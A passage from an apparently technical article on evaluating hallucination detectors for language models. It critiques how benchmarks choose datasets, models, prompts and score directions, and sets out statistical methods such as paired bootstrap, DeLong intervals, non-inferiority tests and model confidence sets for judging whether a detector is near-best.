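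Exact checks such as unit tests also have limits. They catch only the bugs that someone thought to test for, and small models solve few of the problems. Qwen2.5 7B passed on 7%, which leaves few correct answers for computing an AUROC. More importantly, writing a program that fails its tests is different from making a false statement about the world. A detector that is near-best on trivia and poor on code may have benefited from biased trivia labels, or it may be good at one task and bad at the other. Testing it on more code problems can't separate these explanations, but human labels on the trivia answers can.

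## Choosing datasets and models

Besides the labelling protocol, the author chooses each cell's dataset and answering model. A detector that is near-best with one choice can be far behind the best with another.

A broader claim requires a wider range of datasets and models. A claim about short trivia answers from small open-weight models requires tests on several trivia datasets and several such models. A claim about hallucination detection in general also requires tests on summaries, code, arithmetic, tool calls and languages other than English. A claim about a white-box detector cannot extend to models whose weights are secret.

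Belikova and Rykov describe benchmarks by provenance, typology and granularity, which can help in choosing datasets. Provenance is how the errors arose. A model may have made them in ordinary use or under conditions researchers set up to provoke them, or someone may have constructed them. Typology is the kind of error labeled, such as contradicting a supplied document or established facts. Granularity is the unit that gets a label. Two datasets that match on all three properties probably widen the range of errors and labels tested less than you might expect from their different names.

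It also helps to include datasets on which the detector is expected to fail. Detectors that look for disagreement among samples need a dataset like TruthfulQA, where models repeat popular misconceptions and their samples may agree on a wrong answer. Detectors that compare sentences have little to compare when the answer is a single letter, so Li and colleagues had to replace each letter with the text of the chosen option before running the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT.

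### How far the leaders fall behind

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers the widest range of tasks among the studies discussed here. Its 17 datasets fall into eight scenarios: question answering (eight datasets), answers from retrieved documents, summarisation, mathematics (two), science, code (two), tool use and multilingual reading. The main results cover Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with one random seed. GPT-4o-mini labels everything, even code, for which unit tests exist, so the results cover only one labelling protocol.

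Eight scenarios and four models give 32 combinations. The table counts how often each detector comes first or close to it. Where a scenario has several datasets, the count uses the detector's average AUROC across them. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are probes on hidden states. SAR measures uncertainty over sampled answers, weighted by their similarity in meaning.

| Detector | First | Gap at most 0.05 | Gap at most 0.10 | Largest gap | Where |
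|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 5 | 22 | 29 | 0.13 | summarisation, Llama-3.2-3B |
| MIND | 13 | 23 | 28 | 0.15 | code, Qwen3-14B |
| PRISM | 5 | 12 | 22 | 0.19 | retrieved documents, Qwen3-8B |
| SAR | 1 | 5 | 13 | 0.25 | tool use, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Perplexity | 0 | 6 | 16 | 0.30 | science, Llama-3.2-3B |

No detector stays within 0.10 of the best one in every setting, and every detector missing from the table falls more than 0.25 behind in at least one. MIND comes first far more often than SAPLMA, but SAPLMA's largest gap from the best detector is smaller.

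The worst gaps for the two leaders, SAPLMA and MIND, probably include some bad luck, because each is the largest of 32. On summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA scores 0.566 and SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model scores 0.700. The test has 200 summaries, and the 95% intervals (0.48 to 0.65 and 0.63 to 0.77) overlap slightly. On code by Qwen3-14B, MIND scores 0.540 against 0.694 for SEP, another hidden-state probe. Most of that gap comes from HumanEval, a dataset with about 33 test answers. But MIND also trails on the other code dataset, MBPP, with 0.580 against 0.724 for SelfCheckGPT, so its weakness on this code isn't limited to HumanEval.

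Averaging within a scenario can hide larger gaps. MIND is only 0.055 behind on question answering with Qwen3-8B, but on HotpotQA, one of the eight datasets, it scores 0.578 while self-evaluation (asking the model whether its answer is right) scores 0.969. That gap of 0.39 may mean little, because the test may have been very small. To the precision given, every AUROC in the cell is a multiple of 1/128, as would happen if the test had only 64 or 128 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. Eight answers of each kind would give 64 pairs.

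The choice of datasets can make a detector look more consistent. Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets, where MIND is never more than 0.08 behind the best detector. None of the seven covers summarisation or retrieved documents, and in each of those scenarios MIND is more than 0.10 behind with one of the smaller models.

The three leading detectors also relied on labelled training data, which many users can't provide. Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20%. MIND was designed to work without such labels. These cells measure performance on new questions from a familiar dataset, which is much easier than handling a new dataset.

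The amount of training data matters too. In a separate run to measure resource use, the detectors had at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, about 60 for training and 20 for testing. SAR averaged 0.848 and SAPLMA 0.583. With the same model and the full datasets, SAR averages 0.704 and SAPLMA 0.725. Chance accounts for some of the reversal because the test sets were so small, but claims about a trained probe should still include the number of labelled answers it needs.

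### Why 68 cells are not 68 tests

Seventeen datasets and four models make 68 cells, but the cells are not independent. Cells that share a dataset share its questions and reference answers, so one wrong reference can produce wrong labels for all four models. Models from the same family share much of their design and training. Using the same prompt in every cell gives the answers a similar style and length, and using the same judge repeats the same kinds of mistake.

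On Belebele, the multilingual dataset, PRISM is between 0.10 and 0.18 behind the best detector with all four models. On xLAM-Agent, the tool-use dataset, MIND is within 0.013 of the best with all four. Because the results repeat across models, each set of four is closer to one finding than to four separate ones.

Detector rankings are more similar between some models than others. Ranking the detectors by their average over all 17 datasets gives a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between the two Qwen3 models. The correlation is only 0.75 between the two Llama models, which come from different releases, and ranges from 0.63 to 0.82 for pairs of models from different families. A shared family is a reason to suspect dependence, but the amount of dependence has to be measured from the results.

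Dependence doesn't make the statement "near-best in all 68 cells" false. It weakens the inference to conditions nobody tested. If a detector passes in n conditions drawn independently and at random from those of interest, then with 95% confidence the share of conditions in which it would fail is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 68, this limit is 4.3%. If the four models on a dataset always pass or fail together, there are only 17 independent draws and the limit rises to 16%. A claim about model families in general has only two draws, and the limit is 78%. Even these limits are optimistic, because researchers pick datasets and models by hand rather than at random.

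Some cells in the table are less independent than they look because of the software. HaloScope, another hidden-state detector, has the same AUROC to two decimal places (in percent) for both Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, including TriviaQA, which has nearly 2,000 test answers. Two models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so some results or stored data were probably used twice. With Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy and perplexity have identical AUROCs on 13 datasets, probably because of a fallback in the code. When the sampled answers' likelihoods are missing, the entropy method scores only the main answer, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. A robustness claim for length-normalised entropy based on this table would therefore partly describe perplexity. Checking for identical AUROCs takes minutes and catches both problems.

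### Does the ranking invert between models?

Mittal and Mittal compared four detectors on two small models, using 200 TriviaQA questions per model, and concluded that the ranking of detectors "actively inverts" from one model to the other.

| Detector | AUROC, Llama-3.2-3B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap among sampled answers | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| Token margin | 0.718 | 0.887 |
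| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

(Token margin is a confidence measure based on the model's token probabilities.) From top to bottom, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 on Llama and 3, 4, 2, 1 on Qwen. The differences are 2, 2, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 18, so Spearman's correlation is

1 − (6 × 18) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = −0.80

With only four detectors, a correlation of −0.80 is weak evidence that the two rankings are related. If they were unrelated, all 24 possible orders of the detectors would be equally likely. Four of those orders give −0.80 or lower and another four give +0.80 or higher, so the exact two-sided p-value is 8/24, or 0.33. Even a complete reversal would have a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so a comparison of four detectors on two models could never have reached the usual 5% level.

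The ranks are also uncertain, because so few answers are labelled correct (12 from Llama and 5 from Qwen). The 95% intervals for the AUROCs are between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. On Qwen, the four detectors' AUROCs are within 0.036 of each other. The 5 correct and 195 hallucinated answers form 975 pairs, so 0.036 corresponds to 35 pairs. The difference between first and last place could disappear if one correct answer's score moved past the scores of 35 hallucinated answers.

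Mittal and Mittal are more careful in their limitations section, where they call the result a counterexample to the assumption that rankings transfer. That is still too strong, because rankings this uncertain could differ by chance even if the true order were the same on both models. It would be fair to say that the ranking didn't visibly carry over.

The larger benchmark allows a rough check because it includes close counterparts of all four detectors, with perplexity in place of token margin. On TriviaQA, the detectors rank in the same order for all four main models: SelfCheckGPT first, then perplexity, word overlap and semantic entropy. One of these models is Llama-3.2-3B, which Mittal and Mittal also used, but in compressed form. With Llama-3.3-70B, SelfCheckGPT drops to third.

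Rankings still depend on the model. The version of SelfCheckGPT that measures textual similarity ranks fourth of 17 overall with Llama-3.2-3B but fourteenth with both Qwen3 models, so it would look much better in a paper that tested only that Llama model than in one that tested only Qwen3.

### Scores that point the wrong way

A detector's score can be informative but still harmful if it is high for correct answers. A robustness test may miss this reversal, depending on how researchers handle it.

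*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. With three of the methods (semantic entropy, an LLM judge and a check against retrieved documents), correct answers tended to score slightly higher than hallucinated ones. Cherif replaced each of these scores s with 1 − s, which turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. For semantic entropy, Cherif's plausible explanation is that a small model may keep repeating the same misconception when it is wrong, but phrase correct answers in different ways.

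Reversing the semantic entropy score everywhere didn't fix it, because each direction gives an AUROC below 0.5 in at least one test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the reversal raised the AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70, though only 5 of the 200 answers were hallucinations. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-3B, the reversed score has an AUROC of 0.307, so the original score would have had 0.693.

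Reversing the retrieval method's scores was meant to correct them, but it lowered the AUROC over all 600 answers from 0.546 to 0.454. On TruthfulQA alone, it raised the AUROC from 0.38 to 0.62. Pooling answers from different datasets can produce a contradiction like this.

Cherif at least kept one direction per method, so the failures remain visible. Li and colleagues choose the direction separately for each detector and dataset, and they describe fixing it on the full test set. Their results look as though they report

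max(A, 1 − A)

for each cell. There are 1,156 AUROCs for the four main models, and none is below 0.50. That would be extraordinary with directions fixed in advance. CCS, a probe that looks for a direction in the hidden states separating "true" from "false", scores between 0.50 and 0.55 on 7 of the 17 datasets with Llama-3.2-3B. A detector that close to chance should sometimes land just below 0.50.

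Under this rule, semantic entropy in HalluScan would have scored 0.70 on ARC-Challenge and 0.69 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-3B. It would have looked stable, yet a user who deployed it with either direction would have been misled on one of the two datasets. A claim of robustness should rule out such failures, so a test that chooses the direction after seeing the answers can't support it.

The rule also makes useless detectors look better than chance, especially in small cells. The HumanEval AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with 10 answers in one class and 23 in the other. In such a cell, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.11, and taking the better direction each time gives an average of about 0.59. With 100 answers in each class, the average is still 0.53. Many random detectors would therefore pass a floor of 0.55 on HumanEval.

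The gaps in the benchmark can be too small or too large. If a detector needed reversing, its gap would be larger than the published one when the direction is fixed. If the leading detector needed reversing, the other detectors' gaps would be smaller. Trained probes are less affected because they learn their direction from the training labels.

An author can avoid the problem by taking the direction from the method's definition. If theory doesn't settle it, the author can choose one direction on separate labelled data and keep it for every cell. Someone with labelled answers from their own application could reasonably use them to set the direction, but then the detector needs labels, and the claim should include that.

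### The prompt is a condition too

*The Illusion of Progress* compares detectors on the same questions and models with two prompts, one zero-shot and one few-shot. Both ask for an answer as brief as possible, but the few-shot prompt adds five example questions with answers of one or two words, such as "Paris" and "Seven".

The table shows how far each detector's average AUROC over three question-answering datasets falls below the best average among the study's six detectors. The comparison excludes the study's simple length measures. An LLM judge supplied the labels.

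| Detector | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 0.034 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.097 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.142 | 0.024 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| EigenScore | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Effective rank | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.035 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, EigenScore fails on both models without few-shot examples and passes on both with them. Length-normalised entropy goes from far below the best to near-best on Llama but barely changes on Mistral. Semantic entropy is the only detector within 0.011 of the best average in all four columns. An author who ran only the few-shot prompt, an ordinary choice, could have called EigenScore near-best on both models.

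The examples change what the detectors have to detect. On NQ-Open, the set of real search queries, Llama refused 139 questions without the examples and 692 with them. Refusals count as hallucinations here, so their share of Llama's hallucinations rises from about 7% to about 27%. A detector that recognises refusals easily would score higher with the examples without getting any better at finding false statements. The examples also encourage answers in the same format as the references, which narrows the difference between word-overlap labels and the judge's labels.

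Other generation settings, such as temperature, the number of samples and numerical compression of the model, belong on the list because they can also change the answers or the scores. Authors can't test every combination, but they can state the settings in the claim and vary those that users are most likely to change.

### A procedure for choosing cells

Suppose the detector is intended for an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents, in English and German, using open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Writing this down first rules out code, 70B models and trivia questions that come without documents. It also shows that German data is needed, which is easy to forget when most datasets are in English.

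The next step is to list what varies in that use. There might be three kinds of question (a fact from one document, a comparison of several, and a question the documents don't answer), two languages, three model families and two prompts, which makes 36 conditions. It is best to run them all, but if there are too many to run, the author can draw conditions at random, making sure each kind of question, language, family and prompt appears. A random draw keeps the author from favouring conditions that suit the detector, and it gives some basis for conclusions about the conditions left out.

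Before developing anything, the author sets aside one model family and one collection of documents. The detector runs on them only once, after its settings, score direction, tolerance and floor are final. Holding back random questions from familiar datasets is a much weaker test, because a probe can learn the peculiarities of a dataset or model and do well on new questions from it. If the detector fails on the held-back family, the author can still make a claim about the other two families. Adjusting the detector and retesting it turns the held-back family into development data, so the author then needs a new one.

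Each cell also needs a minimum number of hallucinated answers and a minimum number of correct ones. The rarer class sets the limit. For an AUROC near 0.8, the standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

| Hallucinated answers | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 5 | ±0.15 |
| any number, however large | 5 | ±0.14 |
| 100 | 100 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.02 |

Requiring at least 100 answers in each class is a reasonable convention for including a cell, though a claim with a tolerance of 0.02 will usually need more. This minimum would exclude HumanEval as Li and colleagues split it, both TriviaQA cells of Mittal and Mittal, and every cell in HalluScan. In three of HalluScan's 12 combinations of model and dataset, all the answers belong to one class, so AUROC is undefined.

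Reaching the minimum number of hallucinations takes more questions when the model is accurate. If a model is wrong on 2% of questions, finding 100 hallucinations takes about 5,000 answers. It is better to collect more questions that resemble the intended use than to switch to harder ones, because the harder questions may produce a different kind of error. If there aren't enough suitable questions, the author should drop the cell before computing any detector's AUROC and narrow the claim to match.

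## Measuring how near is near-best

Once an author has fixed the cells, a near-best claim depends on the gaps and on how much of each gap could be chance. The main table of *The Illusion of Progress* is a good worked example because whether a detector counts as near-best there depends on the definition. The table gives AUROCs for six detectors on zero-shot answers from Llama and Mistral to three question-answering datasets, with labels from both ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, for 12 cells in total. The only detector not yet described, LogDet, measures the spread of the hidden states within a single answer.

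### Every gap for two detectors

The table gives the gap to best for semantic entropy and EigenScore in each cell.

| Model and dataset | Labels | Best detector | Best AUROC | Gap, semantic entropy | Gap, EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | ROUGE-L | effective rank | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.009 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | judge | semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Llama, SQuAD | ROUGE-L | effective rank | 0.754 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
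| Llama, SQuAD | judge | semantic entropy | 0.705 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | ROUGE-L | semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | judge | semantic entropy | 0.832 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | ROUGE-L | effective rank | 0.925 | 0.089 | 0.052 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | judge | semantic entropy | 0.729 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | ROUGE-L | EigenScore | 0.803 | 0.019 | 0 |
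| Mistral, SQuAD | judge | semantic entropy | 0.701 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | ROUGE-L | effective rank | 0.851 | 0.125 | 0.076 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | judge | semantic entropy | 0.707 | 0 | 0.055 |

The preprint and the version published at EMNLP, a language-technology conference, have the same 72 AUROCs, but one of the values may be wrong. The main table gives perplexity an AUROC of 0.516 for Mistral on SQuAD with ROUGE-L labels. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers to see how AUROC changed. Before any repetition, the AUROCs for the three datasets were 0.852, 0.842 and 0.843. The values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity in the main table exactly, which suggests that the SQuAD value should be 0.842. If so, EigenScore is not best in any cell, and both detectors' average gaps rise by about 0.003, but their largest gaps stay the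 same.

As in OpenHalDet, no AUROC in the table is below 0.50, though several are close, so the researchers may have chosen the direction of some scores after seeing the labels. The calculations below use the table as printed.

The next table is the performance profile of all six detectors, as the number of cells out of 12 that fall within each tolerance.

| Detector | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.125 | Average gap | Largest gap |
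|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0.027 | 0.125 |
| EigenScore | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0.048 | 0.098 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0.084 | 0.285 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 0.092 | 0.287 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.159 | 0.304 |
| LogDet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.207 | 0.323 |

The profiles of the top two detectors, semantic entropy and EigenScore, cross. With a tolerance of 0.05, semantic entropy is near-best in ten of the 12 cells and EigenScore in four. With a tolerance of 0.10, EigenScore is near-best in all 12 and semantic entropy isn't. An author who saw this table before choosing a tolerance could therefore call EigenScore robust by choosing 0.10, even though it comes first in only one cell.

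Other definitions of robustness also disagree about which of the two is better.

| Criterion | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest AUROC | 0.135 | 0.235 | semantic entropy |
| Best and worst rank | 1 and 5 | 1 and 4 | EigenScore |
| Lowest AUROC | 0.701 | 0.638 | semantic entropy |
| Average gap | 0.027 | 0.048 | semantic entropy |
| Largest gap | 0.125 | 0.098 | EigenScore |
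| Largest gap, judge labels only | 0 | 0.098 | semantic entropy |
| Largest gap, ROUGE-L labels only | 0.125 | 0.076 | EigenScore |

(The average gap always ranks detectors in the same order as their average AUROC, because every detector in a cell is subtracted from the same best score.)

Under the definition that combines a tolerance with a floor, neither detector is robust at a tolerance of 0.10 and a floor of 0.65. Semantic entropy's gap exceeds the tolerance in one cell, and EigenScore falls below the floor for both models on SQuAD with judge labels. If the floor is lowered to 0.60, EigenScore passes.

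Most of the disagreement comes from the labels. Semantic entropy is best in every cell with judge labels, while EigenScore has the smaller average gap with ROUGE-L labels (0.031 against 0.055). EigenScore also correlates more strongly with answer length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral) than semantic entropy does (0.44 and 0.63), so some of its success under ROUGE-L probably comes from a bias it shares with that metric. On this evidence, semantic entropy is the better choice for finding false answers, but at a tolerance of 0.05 neither detector can be called near-best under both protocols. The results also depend on which detectors are compared, since removing effective rank would change the best score in four cells.

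### Overlapping intervals don't show equality

The gaps above are estimates from a few thousand questions per dataset. Papers often handle sampling error by giving each AUROC a 95% interval and calling two detectors equal if their intervals overlap. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, similarly counts a model as "statistically indistinguishable" from the leader if its score is above the lower end of the leader's interval.

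Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two detectors perform equally well, because small samples produce wide intervals. In their TriviaQA test with Llama, Mittal and Mittal describe a word-overlap baseline as statistically indistinguishable from semantic entropy. The baseline's AUROC is 0.836 (interval 0.746 to 0.908), and semantic entropy's is 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859). These intervals imply standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.09. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for their difference would run from −0.05 to 0.34. The data are therefore compatible with equal performance, but also with a lead of 0.30 for the baseline.

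Mittal and Mittal also preregistered a prediction that the baseline would fall within the interval of at least one sampling-based detector in at least half of the cells. Preregistration is good practice, but this prediction is easier to confirm with less data, because the intervals are wider. Both models gave so few correct answers that the prediction was likely to succeed even if the detectors differed a lot.

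Intervals can also overlap when the difference is clear. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level when they are 2.77 apart. AUROC estimates in the same cell are usually correlated, because the detectors score the same answers. A sample with many easy questions raises both AUROCs, and this shared error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77, each with an interval of ±0.02, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The intervals overlap, but the difference is 0.03 ± 0.013, which excludes zero.

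We therefore need to compute the interval for the difference. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranks models this way. If the interval for the difference between two models lies entirely on one side of zero, the data establish which model ranks higher. If it contains zero, their order is unresolved, which is different from a tie.

### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

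The paired bootstrap is the simplest way to get the interval:

1. Draw hallucinated answers at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original cell, then do the same with correct answers. Each answer keeps its scores from all the detectors.
2. Compute both AUROCs on the resampled answers and subtract.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

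If several answers come from the same question or document, the author should draw whole questions or documents, because such answers tend to succeed or fail together.

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives a method that needs no resampling. For each hallucinated answer, the method computes V, the share of correct answers that score lower. For each correct answer, it computes W, the share of hallucinated answers that score higher. Ties count as half. In the earlier example with six answers, the hallucinated answers A and B score higher than all three correct answers, and D scores higher than two of them, so the V values are 1, 1 and 2/3. Their average is 8/9, which is the AUROC, and the W values have the same average.

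For two detectors, subtract the V values answer by answer, and the W values likewise. Then

(standard error of the difference)² = variance of the V differences / number of hallucinated answers + variance of the W differences / number of correct answers

The 95% interval is the difference in AUROC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The *roc.test* function in the R package pROC offers both the DeLong and bootstrap methods. It tests whether two AUROCs differ at all, so the interval is more useful than the p-value for a near-best claim.

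Both methods need each detector's score for each answer, saved with an identifier so that scores for the same answer can be paired. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand reasoning over to tools, kept the outcome of each test item in each condition but didn't link the items across conditions. A paired test was therefore impossible, and the paper had to call its claim of equivalence "suggestive".

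Neither method accounts for every source of random variation. Semantic entropy and EigenScore are computed from ten randomly sampled answers, and another ten would give different scores. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a single run, so the size of this variation in its results is unknown. An author can measure it by repeating the sampling in a few cells.

### Testing against the tolerance

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two detectors are equal and looks for evidence against it. Failing to find any doesn't show that they are equal, because the sample may have been too small. For a near-best claim the starting assumption has to be the opposite:

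Null hypothesis: AUROC of the rival − AUROC of the detector ≥ τ

Rejecting this is evidence that the detector is less than τ behind. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. At the 5% level, the detector passes if

gap + 1.645 × standard error of the gap < τ

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same procedure with a two-sided 95% interval, which is slightly stricter because it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645.

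An equivalence test adds a second condition, that the detector isn't better than the rival by τ or more. Near-best claims don't need this condition, because a detector that is much better than a rival can still be near-best. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can substitute for a human annotator, models that were better than the typical annotator passed the non-inferiority version of the test 98.4% of the time and the equivalence version 3.0% of the time.

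*Test of equivalence and non-inferiority for diagnostic accuracy* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2006) applies equivalence and non-inferiority tests to AUROCs measured on the same cases. In its simulations, bootstrapping the standardised difference between AUROCs kept the false-positive rate at the intended level for both symmetric and skewed distributions.

EigenScore's largest gap is a good test case because, at 0.098, it is just inside a tolerance of 0.10. It occurs on Llama's TriviaQA answers with judge labels, where EigenScore scores 0.734 and semantic entropy scores 0.832. The judge accepted 71.1% of the 3,842 answers, so about 2,732 count as correct and 1,110 as hallucinated. The standard approximation gives standard errors of 0.0095 for EigenScore and 0.0080 for semantic entropy.

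The standard error of the gap also depends on the correlation r between the two estimates:

√(0.0095² + 0.0080² − 2r × 0.0095 × 0.0080)

Calculating r requires the individual scores, which the published table doesn't contain. If r is 0.5, the standard error is 0.0088, and the upper limit is 0.098 + 1.645 × 0.0088 = 0.113. This is above 0.10, so EigenScore fails. It also fails if r is 0 (upper limit 0.118) or 0.9 (0.105). EigenScore is within 0.10 of the best in all 12 cells according to the printed figures, but the data don't establish that this is true of the detector itself.

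On Mistral's TriviaQA answers with ROUGE-L labels, EigenScore is 0.076 behind effective rank. The upper limit is 0.087 if r is 0.5 and 0.092 if r is 0, so EigenScore passes in both cases.

### Many rivals and many cells

The detector with the highest measured AUROC may not have the highest true AUROC. The author can avoid guessing which detector is best by testing the detector under evaluation against every rival. If it is less than τ behind each of them, it is less than τ behind the best. With five rivals and 12 cells, this takes 60 tests.

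Authors can test a claim that covers every cell without making each test stricter. Running many tests normally requires that correction, because 60 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false positives if every null hypothesis were true. Here, however, authors make the claim only if all 60 tests pass. If the claim is false, the detector is at least τ behind some rival in some cell, and the test for that rival and cell passes by mistake at most 5% of the time. The chance of a false claim is therefore also at most 5%. The same reasoning covers the floor, which adds one test per cell.

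Naming the cells in which the detector passed requires a correction, because each is a separate claim. Holm's method, a common choice, sorts the p-values of the 12 cells from smallest to largest, where a cell's p-value is the largest of those from the comparisons with its five rivals. It compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. By the approximation used above, EigenScore passes at a tolerance of 0.10 in every cell except Llama's TriviaQA cell with judge labels, with or without Holm's correction.

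Correcting for multiple tests can remove many significant differences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares one way of grading answers with several LLM judges in 27 tests. Eight tests are significant before Holm's correction and three after it.

Requiring a pass in every cell makes false claims rare, but it also makes true claims hard to establish. *AltRA-Test* similarly notes that the more groups of annotators there are, the less likely a model is to pass in all of them. Suppose a detector is exactly as good as its only rival in all 12 cells and the standard error of each gap is 0.009. At a tolerance of 0.02, it passes in a given cell 72% of the time but, if the cells are independent, passes in all 12 only 2% of the time. At a tolerance of 0.05, it almost always passes in all 12. A failure at 0.02 with test sets of this size is therefore weak evidence that the detector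 isn't near-best.

An author can also report the smallest tolerance that the data support and let readers decide whether it counts as near. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for AUROCs that the researchers expect to be near chance. For a gap to best, the smallest supported tolerance is the largest of the 60 upper limits. If r is 0.5 throughout, it is about 0.113 for EigenScore and 0.137 for semantic entropy.

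### Why the top score is too high

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, because a detector is more likely to come first if it was lucky. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a simple formula for the case where all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. The winner's score is too high on average by

σ × m

where σ is the standard error of each score and m is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For six detectors, m is 1.27. With a standard error of 0.01, the winner's AUROC is too high by 0.013 on average.

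The error in a leaderboard's top score can be larger than the improvement over the previous top score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this error for language model leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, which they estimate is 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score is between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

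To estimate the excess, they repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. They then scale down the average difference to account for the full benchmark's larger size. They checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

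Scoring every candidate on the same items makes the winner's score less inflated, because luck that all the candidates share doesn't affect who wins. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) reports an experiment in picking the best of eight model configurations with a budget of 64 test items. The winner's reported accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark is too high by 3.1 points on average when all eight share the items, and by 18.9 points when each gets its own eight. Much of the improvement comes from having eight times as many items per candidate. Detectors in a cell are already scored on the same answers, so they get the benefit of shared luck without any change to the test. If the six detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 0.013 to 0.009.

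The winner's luck inflates the measured gap of the detector under test, which makes a near-best claim harder to support. Suppose all six detectors are equally good and the cell has 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers, so that each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. If the AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5 between detectors, any given detector has an average measured gap of 0.027, although its true gap is zero. It would often miss a tolerance of 0.02 by chance alone. The same luck favors a claim to be best, because the inflated score is then the detector's own.

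### Model confidence sets

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, deal with this uncertainty by reporting a set of candidates that could be the best instead of a single winner. They developed the procedure for economic forecasts, but it works for detectors too:

1. Start with all the detectors in the comparison set.
2. Test the hypothesis that all those remaining are equally good.
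3. If the test rejects it, remove the detector with the worst relative performance and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The remaining detectors form the model confidence set. At the 95% level, and with enough data, the set has at least a 95% probability of containing every detector that is truly best.

For the test in step 2, Hansen and colleagues divide the performance difference between each pair of candidates by its standard error and take the largest absolute value. They then use a bootstrap to estimate how large this maximum would be if all candidates performed equally well. The bootstrap accounts for the fact that a large maximum is more likely by chance when there are many pairs, so a lucky winner doesn't eliminate equally good candidates too often. The original paper also offers a version that compares each candidate with the average of the rest. A programming error affected the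 paper's results for that version, and Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014), in *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”*, recommend the pairwise one.

The original method compares average losses over time, whereas AUROC compares pairs of answers. The author can adapt the method by resampling answers, as in the paired bootstrap, and recomputing all the AUROCs for each resample.

Membership of the set doesn't show that a detector is near-best. Uninformative data produce a large set, which Hansen and colleagues regard as a strength. In a cell with five correct answers, the set may contain every detector, including some that are far behind. In a cell with 100,000 answers, it may exclude a detector only 0.005 behind. For example, EigenScore on Llama's TriviaQA answers with judge labels wouldn't be in the set, because it is about eight standard errors behind semantic entropy even if the two AUROCs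 are treated as independent, but it would pass a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 0.12.

A near-best claim therefore needs a non-inferiority test, which can show that a detector is close to the best. A confidence set supports the claim that a detector may be the best. It is still worth reporting with the test because it shows how many other detectors could be the best in each cell, though it covers only the detectors that the author compared.

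### Choosing the tolerance from the use

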